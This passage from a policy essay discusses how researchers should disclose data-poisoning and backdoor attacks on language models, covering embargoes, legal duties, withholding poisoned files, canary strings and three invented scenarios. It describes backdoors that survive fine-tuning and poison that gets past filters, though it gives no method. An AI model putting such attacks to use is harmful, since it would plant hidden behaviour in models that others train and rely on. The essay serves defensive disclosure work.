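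The conference can also delay publication. Authors can ask USENIX to hold a paper accepted in December 2026 until 11 August 2027, about eight months later. But USENIX lets authors post papers online during review, and many do, so a method may already be public by the time reviewers consider whether to publish it. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has in recent years asked authors about their safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, but that question comes just as late.

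### Legal duties and legal protection

EU and US laws on reporting flaws mostly put duties on companies and government agencies, not on outside researchers. Longpre and colleagues list several. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software makers to have a process for coordinated disclosure, and another EU law requires the same of organisations that run critical infrastructure. US civilian agencies and federal IT contractors must also have disclosure policies. These rules give researchers someone to report flaws to, but they probably don't cover a volunteer who maintains a free dataset.

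The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as an event that has already caused harm, a loss or a breach of policy. Neither a laboratory demonstration of a backdoor nor an unnoticed poisoned document in a training set would normally count. Under the Act, high-risk systems should also have measures against data poisoning where appropriate. A published attack could therefore influence what regulators consider adequate protection, even if nobody had a duty to report it.

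*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by the group Disclose.io, examines ten bills in US states. All of them regulate AI developers, and none protects security researchers who use AI in their work. A Michigan bill, for example, would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks that a model helps to carry out. Disclose.io worries that such rules will discourage legitimate research.

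Companies can offer researchers some protection through a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against those who follow the company's rules. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. Transluce may deny advance notice to developers without a safe harbour, which gives them a reason to offer one.

A safe harbour matters little to researchers who train their own models on their own computers. Researchers need protection when they test whether poison would reach a real training set, which could involve posting on other people's websites or editing Wikipedia. An AI company can't give permission for that. Carlini and colleagues and Graf and colleagues avoided most of this problem by experimenting on their own copies of the data, which left some uncertainty about how well a real attack would work. That uncertainty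 seems acceptable, since a successful test on the live web could poison somebody's model.

### Whom to tell when the attack works on everyone

Private warnings about a general technique would either miss smaller developers or reach so many that the secret might leak, as it did in the PHP embargo. A reasonable compromise is to send the details first to a small group that can act on them, such as the maintainers of an affected dataset, the developers with the most users, and an independent laboratory that can check the result. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could choose the group, so that the researcher doesn't have to decide which competitors get a head start. Soon afterwards, a public warning would tell everyone else what the attack achieves, what access it requires and what they can do about it. A small company would then learn that it should restrict its agents, without seeing the poisoned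 documents.

Developers who release their models' weights can use a warning about a general technique like any other developer, because it concerns the next model they train. A backdoor in weights they have already released is harder to handle. The developer can replace the official copy and ask hosting sites to label the old one, but users still need to know quickly which model to stop using. The trigger should stay private for longer, because anyone who knew it could attack the remaining copies. Transluce makes a similar exception for harmful details about open-weight models that nobody can patch.

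But people also need the trigger to check models that others have built from the original, often under new names. A hosting site could solve part of this problem by running the test itself and publishing only the results.

### What should end an embargo if no patch will

Deadlines for disclosing software flaws are getting shorter. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's limit from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest. For a poisoning attack without a fix, the limit should depend on how long developers need to search their data, test their filters and restrict their agents. Sixty days seems a reasonable starting point, though nobody has measured how long this work takes.

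When the deadline passes, the researcher should publish the finding even if the developers have made no progress. Whether to publish the method should be decided separately, because a fixed deadline can turn out badly when nobody finds a fix, as in the earlier example with invented numbers.

A researcher could decide whether to publish a method by testing whether it would help defenders. The researcher could give a few filter builders the full description and see whether their filters then catch more poison, much as Draganov and colleagues did with their own filter. A large improvement would be a good reason to publish. If the description made little difference, the researcher could keep the method private and repeat the test in, say, six months.

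Supporters of full disclosure would object that repeated reviews amount to withholding. That is a real danger if developers run the reviews, because they have an interest in postponing bad news, so an independent panel would be better. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argued in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* that flaws in AI models need their own version of coordinated disclosure. Longpre and colleagues describe a trial at the DEF CON hacker conference in which an independent panel settled disputes over reported flaws. A panel on poisoning could publish its reasons each time it extended the secrecy, and end the secrecy early if the method leaked or someone found the attack in real training data.

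### What researchers can hold back

Researchers can withhold the poisoned documents and the code that generates them and still publish what readers mainly need to know: what the attacker could do, which models the researchers tested, how much poison they used, how often the attack worked and how often the hidden behaviour appeared without the trigger. Readers also need the results for clean models, for comparison.

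Other measures can make the result easier to check.

- **A harmless version.** Researchers can demonstrate the effect with a behaviour such as gibberish, as in the 250-document study, and release enough for others to repeat that. This is safe only if turning the harmless version into a dangerous one would take real skill.
- **A private check.** An independent laboratory can repeat the dangerous experiment and report whether it worked.
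- **A hash of the withheld files.** If the researchers publish the hash now and the files later, anyone can confirm that the files haven't changed. The hash doesn't prove that the attack works.
- **A partial release.** Researchers can give filter builders some of the poisoned examples and keep the rest for testing. A filter that catches only the examples its builders have seen is not much use. Transluce may withhold some of the inputs it uses to attack models for much the same reason, so that it can later check whether a developer has really fixed the problem.

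Under these measures, most outsiders have to trust someone else's account of the dangerous part of the result. That is acceptable for a set of files that anyone could use, but harder to justify for a scientific claim that other laboratories want to build on.

### Keeping published examples out of training data

A researcher who posts poisoned documents online could accidentally give a future model a backdoor whose trigger is printed in the paper. A few examples in an appendix are unlikely to do this, since even 100 documents weren't enough for the gibberish attack. A dataset of several thousand separate files is riskier, especially if other people copy it to their own pages.

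The usual rules on open science make poisoned text more likely to end up in training data. USENIX accepts a paper only if it provides a stable public link to any material the authors can share, and researchers usually choose sites that AI companies crawl. Poisoned text should be an exception to this rule, even when the researchers see no other reason to withhold it.

A login page keeps out crawlers that respect it, but USENIX wants links used during review not to track the reader. To avoid tracking, authors can instead post an encrypted archive at an open link and give reviewers the password. A crawler that downloaded the archive would get only unreadable data. Malware researchers have long shared samples in password-protected archives.

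Researchers can also add a distinctive string of characters to every file, so that developers can search for it and discard the file. People who write tests for AI models already do this to keep their questions out of training data. The string should go into each file, not just the page that describes the dataset, because crawlers and later users may separate the two. Researchers should add it after the experiments so that it doesn't affect the results. An attacker can delete the string, but it should prevent many accidents at companies that look for it.

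### Three invented findings

Three examples show how these rules might work in practice.

- **A download flaw.** The software that downloads a popular dataset lets a stranger replace some of the files. The maintainer could fix it within a week.
- **A 400-document result.** Researchers find that 400 documents are enough to plant a harmful backdoor in every size of model they try, and that it survives fine-tuning. No filter they test stops it reliably.
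- **A poisoned file set.** Researchers have 2,000 finished files aimed at the next version of a named model. The files work on an imitation of the developer's training pipeline, but nobody knows whether they would get past the real filters.

| Finding | Who hears first | When the public hears | What stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download flaw | The maintainer and the makers of the software | After the fix, or after 45 days | Nothing |
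| 400-document result | A coordinator, the main developers and an independent laboratory | After 60 days | The documents and the code that generates them, subject to review |
| Poisoned file set | The developer of the named model, immediately | Once the developer has searched its data, or after 60 days | The files and the code that generates them, with no release date |

The **download flaw** is the easiest case. Most supporters of full disclosure would give the maintainer a few weeks to fix it, and a fix removes the main reason for withholding the details. The maintainer should then publish hashes of the original files so that earlier users can check their copies.

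The three positions would differ if the maintainer never replied. Supporters of coordinated disclosure would publish at the deadline, and supporters of full disclosure might publish sooner. Supporters of withholding would tell people to stop using the dataset without explaining why. That would work for a while, but the flaw is simple enough that attackers would find it from the warning. Publishing the details at the deadline seems better, because users could then check their own copies.

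All three sides could agree to announce the 400-document result, since developers need to know that a huge dataset won't protect them. They would disagree about the documents and the code. Supporters of full disclosure would say that outsiders can't build a good filter without them. Supporters of coordinated disclosure would share them privately at first and expect to publish them at the deadline, and supporters of withholding would want no deadline. The number 400 should be public because developers need it to judge what their filters must catch, though some might keep it secret because attackers could use it to estimate how much work they face. The dispute over the documents is partly about facts, and the test with a few filter builders could help settle it.

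Nearly everyone would tell the developer about the **poisoned file set** before posting anything, except supporters of strict full disclosure. The developer could search for the 2,000 files and block exact copies within days. This is close to a patch, but an attacker could get around it by changing the files, and other developers would still be exposed.

Once the developer has blocked the files, supporters of full disclosure could reasonably argue that publishing them would no longer threaten the named model and would help everyone else build filters. Supporters of coordinated disclosure would want other developers to have the files first. Supporters of withholding would keep them private, and here they have the better argument, because a finished set of files helps amateurs most, and filter builders could request it privately.

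The researchers should still publish the finding, including the name of the model, because its customers have an interest in knowing about the threat. If the developer found any of the files in data it had already used for training, it should warn those customers immediately instead of waiting 60 days. The customers could then restrict what their agents could do while the developer tested the model.
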